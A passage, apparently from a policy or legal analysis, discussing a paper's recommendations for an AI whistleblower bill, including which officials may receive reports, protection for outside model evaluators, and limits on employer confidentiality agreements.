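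The paper also recommends adding state regulators and attorneys general to the bill's list of recipients. This would invite more reports like the one in the fourth test case unless Congress also told employees where to send secret information. Another recommendation would cover outside evaluators who test unreleased models under a written agreement. They may see the same dangerous outputs as company staff but often lack a federal contract that would give them access to an existing secure channel.

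The paper's proposal would also forbid employers from impeding or discouraging protected reports, including through confidentiality agreements. A company could still prohibit disclosures that break federal law if the lawful-act limit stayed, because those disclosures would not be protected. But the company could violate the new rule if its policy were so broad that staff reasonably thought they could not send even a plain warning. An employer could comply by adopting the split-report clause as company policy and giving staff the federal office's phone number.
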